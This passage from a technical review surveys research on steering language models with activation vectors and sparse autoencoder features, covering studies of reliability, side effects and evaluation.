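A badly chosen layer doesn't explain these failures. When Tan and colleagues tried other layers for the worst sets, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used. Changing the model may not help much either, because the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both Llama and Qwen. The rank correlation between steerability in the two models was 0.77, and the researchers found high correlations with two further models, one with 70 billion parameters. This consistency may not extend to other steering methods. *Steering off Course*,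 a workshop paper that tested three different methods on up to 36 models, reports substantial variability in how well they worked.

### Answer letters and "Yes" or "No"

Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors had picked up details of the question format. Although they had made A and B the target answer equally often, and had done the same with "Yes" and "No", these details often predicted how well steering worked. Vectors tended to work better when the target answer was "Yes". The letter that worked better depended on the behaviour. It was B for accepting a neutral change of goal and A for a language model's awareness of what it is.

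A cue like this can produce the pattern in the table. Suppose the target answer is "Yes" for question 1 and "No" for question 2, and each unit of the vector adds 0.5 to the target answer's lead and 1 to the lead of "Yes" over "No". The slope is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the first question and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the second. If a set contained equal numbers of each kind of question, steering would have the reverse of its intended effect on half of the inputs, while the average effect remained positive.

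Correcting for the model's general preference for "Yes" would not solve this, because it would add the same number to every value in a row of the table and leave the slope unchanged. Balancing the training questions didn't solve it either, which is harder to explain. Suppose the target behaviour always adds (1, 0) to the activation, and the letter B adds (0, 2) compared with A. The difference between the two activations is (1, 2) when the target is B and (1, −2) when it is A. In a balanced set, these average to (1, 0), so the letter's contribution disappears from the vector.

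A fixed contribution from each letter therefore can't be the whole cause. Later layers may respond differently to the same vector depending on which letter goes with the target answer, but Tan and colleagues did not establish the mechanism. The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between inputs for some behaviours, but most of it remained unexplained for others. They expect that vectors are also sensitive to cues that nobody has identified. Ordinary conversations don't have lettered answers, so those other cues probably matter more in practice.

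### How well vectors transferred

Tan and colleagues tested transfer by adding an instruction to the system prompt or the start of the user's message. The instruction either encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For the set about being watched, they told the model that it believed humans were watching it or that it believed they were not. In two of the four tests, they trained the vector on the standard prompt and added an instruction only for testing. In the other two, they trained it with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and tested it with a user message that discouraged it, or the reverse.

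Many vectors transferred well. The rank correlation between steerability on the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so a vector that was among the best on the original prompts was usually among the best on the new ones. But a rank correlation reflects only the order of the vectors, so it would still be 1 if every vector lost half its effect. Steerability fell on average when the prompt changed, more so for Qwen, and some vectors lost much more of their effect than others.

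A drop in steerability could mean that the vector transferred badly, or that the behaviour is harder to steer under the new prompts with any vector. To distinguish these, Tan and colleagues divided the original vector's steerability on the new prompts by that of a vector trained on those prompts. If the original vector scores 0.6 and the new one 0.8, this relative steerability is 0.75. They gave both vectors the same length so that neither would score higher just for being longer.

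Relative steerability tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the two prompts. The relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen between relative steerability and the difference in the model's unsteered preferences. Tan and colleagues still consider this relationship a problem, because developers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. Vectors trained under two prompts also pointed in less similar directions when the model behaved more differently under them, with correlations of −0.63 and −0.86.

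These prompt changes were fairly modest, since the questions and answer format stayed the same and the added instruction was always about the behaviour itself. Tan and colleagues note that earlier work found a model's multiple-choice preferences generally agree with what it writes freely, but they did not test whether a vector trained on lettered answers has the same effect in a long conversation.

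### Predicting reliability from the training activations

In a master's thesis that extends the workshop paper, Braun looked for signs in the training activations that a vector would be unreliable. He computed each vector from 250 pairs of activations in Llama 2 and tested it on 500 other questions.

One measure was directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each training pair. In the example with the letters, the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) each have a cosine of 0.45 with their average, (1, 0), so the agreement is 0.45. It would be 1 if every pair had the difference (1, 0).

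Another measure was how well the vector's direction separates activations for the target answer from those for the other answer. Braun projected both groups onto the line through their means and calculated

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two projected groups and σ₊ and σ₋ their standard deviations. Suppose the means are 1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4, and a cut-off halfway between the means would put only about 2% of the activations on the wrong side (assuming bell-shaped distributions). If they are 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% would be on the wrong side.

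Across the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement and better separation had larger steering effects and fewer reversed inputs, and all of these rank correlations were statistically significant. For the six most steerable behaviours, the activations clustered tightly around two distinct means, and steering reversed between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts. For the six least steerable behaviours, the two groups of activations overlapped, and steering reversed about half of the inputs.

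Braun also compared the average length of the differences with the length of the steering vector. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 4 for the least steerable ones, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel when averaged. This is nearly the same measure as directional agreement. If all the differences Δᵢ have the same length L and their average is d, then the average of Δᵢ · d is d · d, and

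average cosine = ‖d‖² / (L‖d‖) = ‖d‖ / L

A ratio of 2 therefore corresponds to an average cosine of 0.5, and a ratio of 4 to 0.25. Even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical training pair's difference is roughly 60 degrees from the vector meant to represent it.

This cancellation may also explain part of the link between agreement and effect size. When the differences disagree, the vector is shorter, so a coefficient of 1 changes the activations less, and Braun did not scale the vectors for different behaviours to the same length. The number of reversed inputs is better evidence than effect size, because shortening a vector doesn't change its direction.

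Braun then checked whether other directions separated the two groups better. The groups barely overlapped along the direction that a logistic regression classifier learned, even for the least steerable behaviours. But Braun trained each classifier on 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each and measured separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are random. The result therefore doesn't show that the model represents each of these behaviours along a single direction that averaging fails to find.

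Linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for the spread of each group, gave a third direction. Separation along this direction did not correlate significantly with separation along the line between the means. Braun nevertheless concludes that separation along any of the three directions predicts reliability, though the evidence is much stronger for the direction used in steering.

### Seven vectors for each behaviour

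If low agreement came from poor training prompts, better prompts might produce more reliable vectors. Braun and colleagues tested this with seven types of prompt, built from up to three elements: an appended answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five example questions with answers. All seven types produced vectors that increased the preference for the target answer on average, and none was clearly the best. But steering had the opposite effect on 29% to 43% of inputs, depending on the prompt type.

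Vectors for the same behaviour often differed greatly between prompt types, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this, because two vectors from the same prompt type had a cosine similarity above 0.99 when each came from at least 200 pairs.

The low cosines between the seven vectors don't prove that the model represents the behaviour in several different ways. Two vectors can be almost at right angles and still share the part that affects the answer. For example, (0.3, 0.95, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.95) have a cosine of only 0.09, but both move the activation by 0.3 along the first axis. If only that axis influenced the answer, they would steer equally well.

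The instruction-only prompts are a problem for directional agreement as a general measure of quality. Braun measured the cosine between a vector from part of the training data and one from all of it, which is higher when the differences agree more closely. The average cosine was at least 0.96 for every behaviour with instructions alone, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.91 with appended letters alone. Yet the instruction vectors were no more reliable. Every positive prompt for a behaviour began with the same instruction, and every negative prompt with the opposite one, so the differences may have agreed mainly because they all reflected this fixed text.

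There were exceptions among the letter-only vectors too. The behaviour that ranked 32nd out of 36 for steerability had an average cosine of 0.90, about the same as the top-ranked behaviours. Directional agreement can help a developer compare behaviours when the training prompts all have the same form, but a high average cosine doesn't guarantee that a vector will work.

Braun also found that mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer across the seven prompt types, with many correlations above 0.8. The inputs on which steering worked well varied much more between prompt types, and some of those correlations were negative. If one vector steers the model the wrong way on a question, another vector for the same behaviour may therefore steer it the right way.

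### Why a fixed vector fails on some inputs

Braun lists four possible reasons why steering vectors are unreliable and favours the idea that adding one fixed vector is too simple an operation. If changing a behaviour requires a different change to the activations for each input, no single vector can work for every input. In that case, one would expect both the low agreement between training pairs and the overlap between the two groups of activations.

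But low agreement can also arise simply because the answer letters differ. In the example with the letters, the behaviour has exactly the same direction, (1, 0), in every pair, yet the agreement is only 0.45. Whenever the training prompts end in an answer letter, some of the disagreement must come from the letters. Braun regards the bias towards certain answers as one instance of a broader disagreement between directions, but did not measure how much disagreement would remain without this bias. Braun also did not test whether a more flexible method would steer the difficult behaviours reliably, which would be the most direct evidence for this explanation.

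Steering strength is a less likely cause. If some inputs needed much stronger steering than others, one coefficient could not suit them all. Braun found that, for every behaviour, the lengths of the activation differences clustered around a single typical value, and their relative spread was similar for steerable and unsteerable behaviours. This evidence is indirect, because the distance between two training activations is not necessarily the amount of steering needed to change an answer. But steering too weakly in the right direction would normally have a small effect rather than a reversed one. Tan and colleagues also found that the overall trends in steerability stayed much the same when they used other ranges of coefficients.

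A third explanation is that steering both produces activations the model doesn't normally produce and changes other features entangled with the target. Neither the thesis nor the workshop paper measured how steering affected unrelated behaviours, so they provide little evidence about entanglement. Tan and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence for it, because the same vector affected both the behaviour and the choice of answer letter. Abnormal activations are unlikely to explain why some behaviours were harder to steer than others, because the most steerable behaviours had the longest vectors, which moved the activations furthest at the same coefficient.

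Finally, the right steering direction may change with the context, which is consistent with the differences between training pairs and the mixed results for individual inputs. Tan and colleagues' results on changed prompts are more direct evidence, since vectors trained under different instructions diverged as the model's behaviour did. Braun tested each vector only on questions from the set it came from, so the thesis results don't cover new topics or writing styles.

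This explanation is hard to separate from Braun's preferred one, because a direction that changes with the context is one way a fixed vector could be too simple. A method that calculates a different push for each activation, as AlphaSteer does with its matrix, could in principle handle such a change. But it might not do so on new prompts, because a more flexible method can also fit accidental patterns in its training examples.

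## Removing one feature in many contexts

When one group removed the same SAE feature in many contexts, the change in the output rarely followed a single pattern. Researchers also disagree about how well single features steer. SAE training is meant to give each concept its own feature, which could make features more consistent than steering vectors built from contrasting prompts. Those vectors are averages, which may be one reason they fail on some inputs.

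### The AxBench dispute

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE features with other ways of making a model write about a given concept. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope features. For each concept, they steered the model at 14 strengths while it followed ten ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

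score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, and a rating of 0 on any of the three makes the score 0. This scoring penalises steering that forces the concept into an answer but ruins the rest of it. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to score it.

They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The score is the probability that a method gives a higher reading to a passage containing the concept than to one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

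| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe, a vector trained only to detect | 0.098 | 0.940 |

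Using the SAE feature that best detected the concept, instead of the one with the matching label, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst steering vectors. A direction that recognises a concept well can therefore be poor for producing it, as one would expect if later layers read and write features along different directions.

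Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive, but attributed part of the result to the feature labels. Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, so a feature could score badly because its label was wrong.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the problem was largely the choice of features. They developed two scores to distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes. Both scores start with the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would promote most if the later layers were skipped.

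The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They then look at whichever token from the list ranks highest as the next token:

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without steering

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the vocabulary size. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a token ranked 2,560th loses only 1% of its value. In practice, the output score nearly equals the increase in the token's probability.

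One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of the word "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model just repeated "hair".

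Arad and colleagues measured both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third of the layers, and both scores were low in the middle. Few features scored high on both, and steering with those that did often had odd effects. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

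They then steered with these features and counted how many tokens from each feature's list appeared in the generated text. Without any selection, the average was 0.5–0.6 per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to 1.1–1.4, while keeping the same number of random features made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, since the output score already measures whether amplifying a feature promotes the tokens on its list. But the method also helped on AxBench, where the judge rates the concept in the label. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

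| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, as Arad and colleagues measured them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing their filtered features with the scores in AxBench. Their own scores without filtering were already much higher than AxBench's, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

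Filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the evaluation. The filtered SAE scores therefore cover fewer concepts than those for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting, and the remaining concepts may be easier. A developer who needs to steer a particular concept might find that no feature for it passes the filter.

Later work supports the view that feature selection matters. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got SAE features close to LoRA's performance on AxBench by selecting and labelling them with a supervised procedure. This procedure needs labelled examples, so it gives up one advantage of SAEs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing features by statistical score alone is suboptimal. None of these AxBench results puts SAE features ahead of prompting, which scored far higher than LoRA in the original tests.

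The output score comes from a single three-word prompt. A high score shows that a feature can promote certain tokens, but not that it promotes the same tokens in other contexts.

### Comparing the effects of one ablation

Hoang and colleagues tested this by ablating each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active. They used SAEs of three designs, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each context, they ran the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, then on the same reconstruction without the feature, and subtracted one set of logits from the other:

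Δ = logits(ĥ − fᵢ(h) dᵢ) − logits(ĥ)

Removing feature i only subtracts fᵢ(h) dᵢ from the input to the later layers. This vector has the same direction in every context, and only its length varies. If the effects on the logits point in different directions across contexts, the later layers must be responding differently to changes in the same direction.

The baseline is the reconstruction because a comparison with the original activation would also include the SAE's error. In the toy SAE from the start, removing feature A would then appear to change the activation by (−2, −1) instead of (−1.6, −1.2). The error changes with the context, so it could make a consistent feature look inconsistent.

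Both runs leave out the error, so they use an activation that the model would not have computed itself. The later layers might respond differently to the same ablation if the error were still there.

To measure how well a feature's effects agree, Hoang and colleagues took the cosine between the logit changes for every pair of contexts and averaged them. Suppose there are only three tokens, "apple", "car" and "chair", and two features have these effects when ablated:

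| | Feature 1: change in logits | Feature 2: change in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | (−2, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) |
| Context 2 | (−4, 0, 0) | (0, −2, 0) |
| Context 3 | (−4, −3, 0) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Cosines for the three pairs | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Agreement | 0.87 | 0 |

Feature 1 mostly supports "apple", so ablating it has a similar effect each time. The effect is twice as large in context 2 as in context 1, but the cosine between the two effects is still 1 because cosine ignores size. Feature 2 supports a different word in each context, and its agreement is 0. Hoang and colleagues counted a feature as having one consistent direction if its agreement was at least 0.80.

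Effects can be related even when their agreement is low. If an ablation had exactly opposite effects in two contexts, their cosine would be −1, but both would lie along the same line. Hoang and colleagues therefore also looked for effects along one line with opposite signs, effects that formed several groups, and low-dimensional effects, which combine a few shared directions in different proportions. They called a feature's effects diffuse if spread over many dimensions, and undefined if they fitted none of these descriptions.

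The agreement measure is strict because it covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose ablating a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 1, but also shifts every other token's logit by about 0.002 in a pattern that depends on the context. With 256,000 tokens, these shifts together form a vector about as long as the change to "France", so agreement would be only about 0.5. The feature would still be reliable for a developer who cared only about its effect on "France".

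### Facts and operations

Hoang and colleagues expected consistency to depend on what a feature does. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word.

They looked for pointer-like features with four tasks:

- In the copying task, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
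- In Word Content, the prompt assigns a label to certain trigger words. For example, a list that contains "produce" and "smell" might have the label "find".
- PrOntoQA, which tests rules about invented categories, might state that every "storpist" is a "stopin" and ask the model to apply the rule again.
- In the translation task, the prompt gives a few translated words and asks for another.

The features selected for each task were those active on the final token of at least 90% of the prompts, including prompts from nearly every group of similar prompts. This gave 4 to 78 features for each combination of task and SAE. There were 239 selections in total, with some features selected for more than one task.

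The value-like features came from a test called RAVEL. For the prompt "The city of Paris is located in the country of", the goal is to change the model's answer to Japan by copying feature values from a prompt about Tokyo, without changing its answers about other attributes of Paris, such as its language. An optimisation procedure selects the features to copy. Hoang and colleagues analysed the selected features that had a measurable effect in at least eight contexts.

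| Features | Analysed | One consistent direction | Low-dimensional | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 3 (1.3%) | 74 (31%) | 159 (67%) |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 (0.1%) | 1,078 (14%) | 1,860 (24%) | 4,760 (62%) |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 424 (36%) | 277 (24%) | 441 (38%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 530 (30%) | 452 (26%) | 759 (43%) |

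For another 26 value-like features, the effects either lay along one line with opposite signs or fell into several groups. Hardly any feature in either population had a single consistent direction. The populations differ most clearly in the low-dimensional column, which contains 14–36% of the value-like features but about 1% of the pointer-like ones.

A low-dimensional effect is partly predictable. Someone who knew its few directions could roughly predict the kinds of change to expect, but not which one a new prompt would produce. For example, Hoang and colleagues suggest that ablating a feature for France might raise the logits of other countries in one sentence and of other languages in another. Steering along any one of these directions could also change related outputs.

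The pointer-like result follows partly from how the researchers selected the features. The copying task has a different random answer in each group of prompts, and the researchers chose only features that were active on nearly all of them. If such a feature helps the model give the right answer, ablating it must affect different tokens in different prompts, as with feature 2 in the example. The result confirms, unsurprisingly, that these features don't support one fixed word.

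The value-like result was less predictable in advance, because those features did not have to be active on nearly every prompt. But between 40% and 59% of the selected features had too few usable contexts to be analyzed. A feature that fires for only one country may be both more consistent and more likely to be excluded.

### Nine features that the model needed

A feature can be important even if its effect on the logits is inconsistent. Hoang and colleagues ablated all the pointer-like features for a task at once, on prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy without the ablation was 100%. This time they kept the SAE's error. For comparison, they ablated 20 random feature sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features fired.

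On Word Content, ablating nine features of the TopK SAE cut accuracy to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% for the random sets. None of the nine had a single consistent direction. Five had undefined effects, three had diffuse effects and one had a low-dimensional effect.

| Task | SAE | Features ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after random ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
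| Copying | TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Word Content | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| PrOntoQA | Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| Translation | TopK | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

For all four tasks and all three SAEs, ablating the selected features had a larger effect than ablating the random ones, although the difference was small for copying with the ReLU SAE. The researchers ablated whole sets of features, so they could not tell whether each feature was necessary.

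Feature 2 in the example shows that a feature can be both important and inconsistent. Ablating it always makes the correct word less likely, so accuracy falls, but the correct word is different each time. Its effect on performance is predictable even though its effects on the logits have nothing in common.

The same could happen with behaviours that developers want to steer. A refusal might begin with "I" in an English conversation and "Je" in a French one, so a feature that reliably caused refusals could still have low agreement. Low agreement shows that researchers can't use the tokens that changed on one prompt to predict which will change on another. They have to measure the behaviour itself to find out whether it changes reliably.

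The sets of features selected for different tasks also overlapped. With the TopK SAE, the features shared by copying and Word Content made up 40% of all the features selected for either task. The sets contained five and nine features respectively, so four of the five copying features were also selected for Word Content. A developer who ablated those nine to stop the model from matching trigger words to labels would probably also damage its ability to copy. None of the pointer-like features was among the value-like ones, so the damage from shared features might not extend to facts about countries.

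### What might differ in other layers or under steering

All of these results come from layer 12 of one small model, Gemma-2-2B. That layer is about halfway through the model, where Arad and colleagues found that few features directly promote particular tokens. Features in later layers may have more consistent effects, because less computation remains between them and the output. In the last layer, ablating a feature would change the logits in nearly the same direction every time, apart from the effects of normalisation. The two studies are compatible, because most of the good output features that Arad and colleagues found were much later in the model.

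Hoang and colleagues studied only ablation, not amplification. Amplification usually makes a larger change, and does so even where the feature is inactive. It may well have inconsistent effects too, because how quickly an output changes as a feature is amplified depends on the context, but their experiments don't measure this. Very strong amplification can also make the effect more uniform without making it more useful, as when amplifying the "hair" feature made the model repeat one word.

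### SAEs with random directions

SAE features could also have inconsistent effects if they don't correspond to the concepts the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard quality measures would reveal such a mismatch. They trained SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random starting values, and compared them with fully trained SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

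One of their tests was RAVEL, which they used to score how well an SAE supports causal editing. The score averages two things: how often the intervention changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. These are the results for one SAE design, with about 74,000 features:

| What the researchers restricted | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fully trained) | 85% | 0.720 |
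| Decoder directions stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 79% | 0.728 |
| Same, within 0.9 | 73% | 0.712 |
| Same, within 0.95 | 69% | 0.681 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 57% | 0.554 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 48% | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, and therefore that a good editing score can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The SAE whose directions had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 does match them, but the ones with completely fixed parts match them much less well. An intervention that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact but would always preserve the others. Compared with that baseline, the SAE with a fixed random decoder achieved little.

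A decoder direction can also keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still point substantially towards a concept. For example, a direction that starts at (1, 0) can move to (0.8, 0.6) without breaking the limit, and it then has a cosine of 0.6 with (0, 1). Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The editing scores generally fall as the limit becomes stricter, which would make sense if editing depends largely on the learned part of each direction.

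Results for other layers and models are inconclusive. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones. The test can hardly distinguish good features from bad ones if none of them does much better than no intervention. The fully trained SAE was significantly better at editing in 20 of the 30 comparisons overall.

The result still weakens the case that successful edits prove individual features are meaningful. RAVEL changes many features at once, and an optimiser with tens of thousands to choose from can combine directions that mean little on their own into a useful edit. The same problem affects the value-like features that Hoang and colleagues studied, because they came from the same kind of test on the same layer. For the ReLU SAE, the procedure selected 12,900 of the 65,536 features, or about a fifth. It seems unlikely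 that so many are specifically about which country a city is in, and some of the inconsistency may come from features that have little to do with that.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They gave 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions and made some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The TopK design recovered 43%. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but these results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong directions.

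If a feature's direction mixes several of the model's concepts, ablating the feature could affect different concepts in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues did not run their analysis on SAEs with random directions, so their results don't show whether trained features are any more consistent than nearly random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

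## Steering 67 behaviours and measuring each one's effect on the rest

Most of the experiments so far tested for a few side effects chosen in advance. If the pro-life feature had made the model worse at debugging code, for example, the Claude study would not have detected it. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered 67 behaviours one at a time and measured all 67 each time. A typical steering vector changed 22–33 other behaviours, and the researchers could partly predict the direction of these changes without steering the model.

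### How the measurement works

The list covers behaviours that a developer might want to adjust, such as asking clarifying questions, using analogies, writing tests for code, showing empathy and refusing risky requests. For each one, the researchers built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They did this for three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and added the vectors to the residual stream at one middle layer:

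h′ = h + α n̄ v

The vector v has length one and n̄ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so a coefficient α of 0.02 gives a push 2% as long as a typical activation. The researchers kept a vector only if it changed the behaviour it targeted in the intended direction, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They still measured the behaviours they could not steer.

A prompt can reveal a change in a behaviour only if it gives the model an opportunity to show that behaviour. For example, a request for a poem can't reveal whether the model asks for confirmation before deleting files. The researchers therefore used 96 prompts of six kinds, including vague requests ("Book me a flight."), coding problems, angry complaints and questions that might or might not be harmful.

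The measured effect of steering also depends on the range of strengths tested. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. The intended behaviour usually strengthened up to a moderate coefficient and then weakened, while the text became steadily less coherent. A straight line fitted to the whole range would often slope downwards, as if the vector suppressed the behaviour it was meant to strengthen. Ong and colleagues avoided this by finding the widest range of coefficients over which each vector still produced normal text. They required that the text not be too repetitive and that its perplexity (a measure of how improbable it is for the unsteered model) rise by at most 20%.

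They then chose five evenly spaced coefficients in the range and generated four responses to each prompt at each coefficient. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every response on every behaviour, usually from 1 to 4. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. For example, if the probabilities of ratings 1 to 4 are 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, the score is 2.9.

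Suppose that steering one behaviour gives these average scores for another:

| Steering coefficient | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.40 | 2.42 | 2.50 | 2.54 | 2.64 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.06. The range from the strongest push against the steered behaviour to the strongest push towards it is 4 wide, so the change across it is 0.06 × 4 = 0.24 points. Compared with the unsteered model, the change is half as large, or 0.12 points.

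The actual ranges were much narrower, from ±0.008 for one vector on Gemma-3-4B to ±0.8 for one on Qwen. A slope of 6 over a range of ±0.02 would give the same change of 0.24. Multiplying the slope by the width of the range puts vectors with different ranges on a common scale, but the researchers compared effect sizes only within a model.

These numbers form a table that Ong and colleagues call the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each matrix required about 128,000 responses and more than 8 million scores.

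If the effects are linear, a weaker push reduces the intended change and the side effects in the same proportion. The researchers found only slight curvature. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* likewise reports that the intended effect and the side effects generally increase together with steering strength. Lowering the coefficient therefore usually weakens an intervention without making it more precise.

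### How common the side effects were

With thousands of pairs to test, some would look significant by chance, so Ong and colleagues used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant pairs to 5%.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant pairs | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
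| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median significant change, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant changes above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Behaviours are scored from 1 to 4, and most of these changes are modest, but a few are large. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative, meaning unrequested suggestions and next steps, by 1.09 points, and steering towards more secure code raised it by 0.92. The number of side effects also varied widely. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours on this model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

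The results were fairly reproducible. When the researchers built the matrix separately from two halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across models. Changes smaller than about 0.1 were hard to detect, so there may be more side effects than were measured.

Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal coefficient. This suggests that the size of the intervention alone does not cause these side effects, but the test covered only six entries of the matrix and used one random seed. O'Brien and colleagues did not have this comparison when they amplified refusal features in Phi-3 Mini.

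A random direction is also a weak control, because it is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model uses. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two stricter controls: a vector built from training examples with shuffled labels, and a direction matched for how much it changes the model's output on unrelated text. Such controls might show that some of the 22–33 side effects come from disturbing any direction the model uses, whatever behaviour the vector represents.

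### Elaboration against terseness

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix for each model. In a pattern of this kind, each steered behaviour has one number, each measured behaviour has another, and the predicted change is their product. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Steered behaviour | Effect on giving examples (0.9) | Effect on punchy copy (−0.6) |
|---|---|---|
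| Initiative (1.0) | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Minimal answers (−0.8) | −0.72 | 0.48 |

In the real matrices, taking initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation step by step were at one end of the pattern, with minimal answers and punchy advertising copy at the other. Steering towards almost any behaviour that makes a response more elaborate therefore tended to strengthen the other elaborate behaviours and weaken the terse ones.

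Explained variance mostly reflects the large effects. For about half of the significant pairs, most of the change came from something other than this pattern, so many side effects would probably remain even if a developer could hold the amount of elaboration constant.

The judge might have scored longer responses higher on many behaviours just because they were longer. To test this, the researchers used unsteered responses to estimate how each score depended on length, then removed that dependence from the steered scores. The pattern remained, explaining 71–76% of the variance in the adjusted matrices. But a vector's position in the pattern correlated at 0.93 or higher with how much it changed the length of responses. Most likely, steering made the model write more or less, and longer responses actually contained more examples and suggestions.

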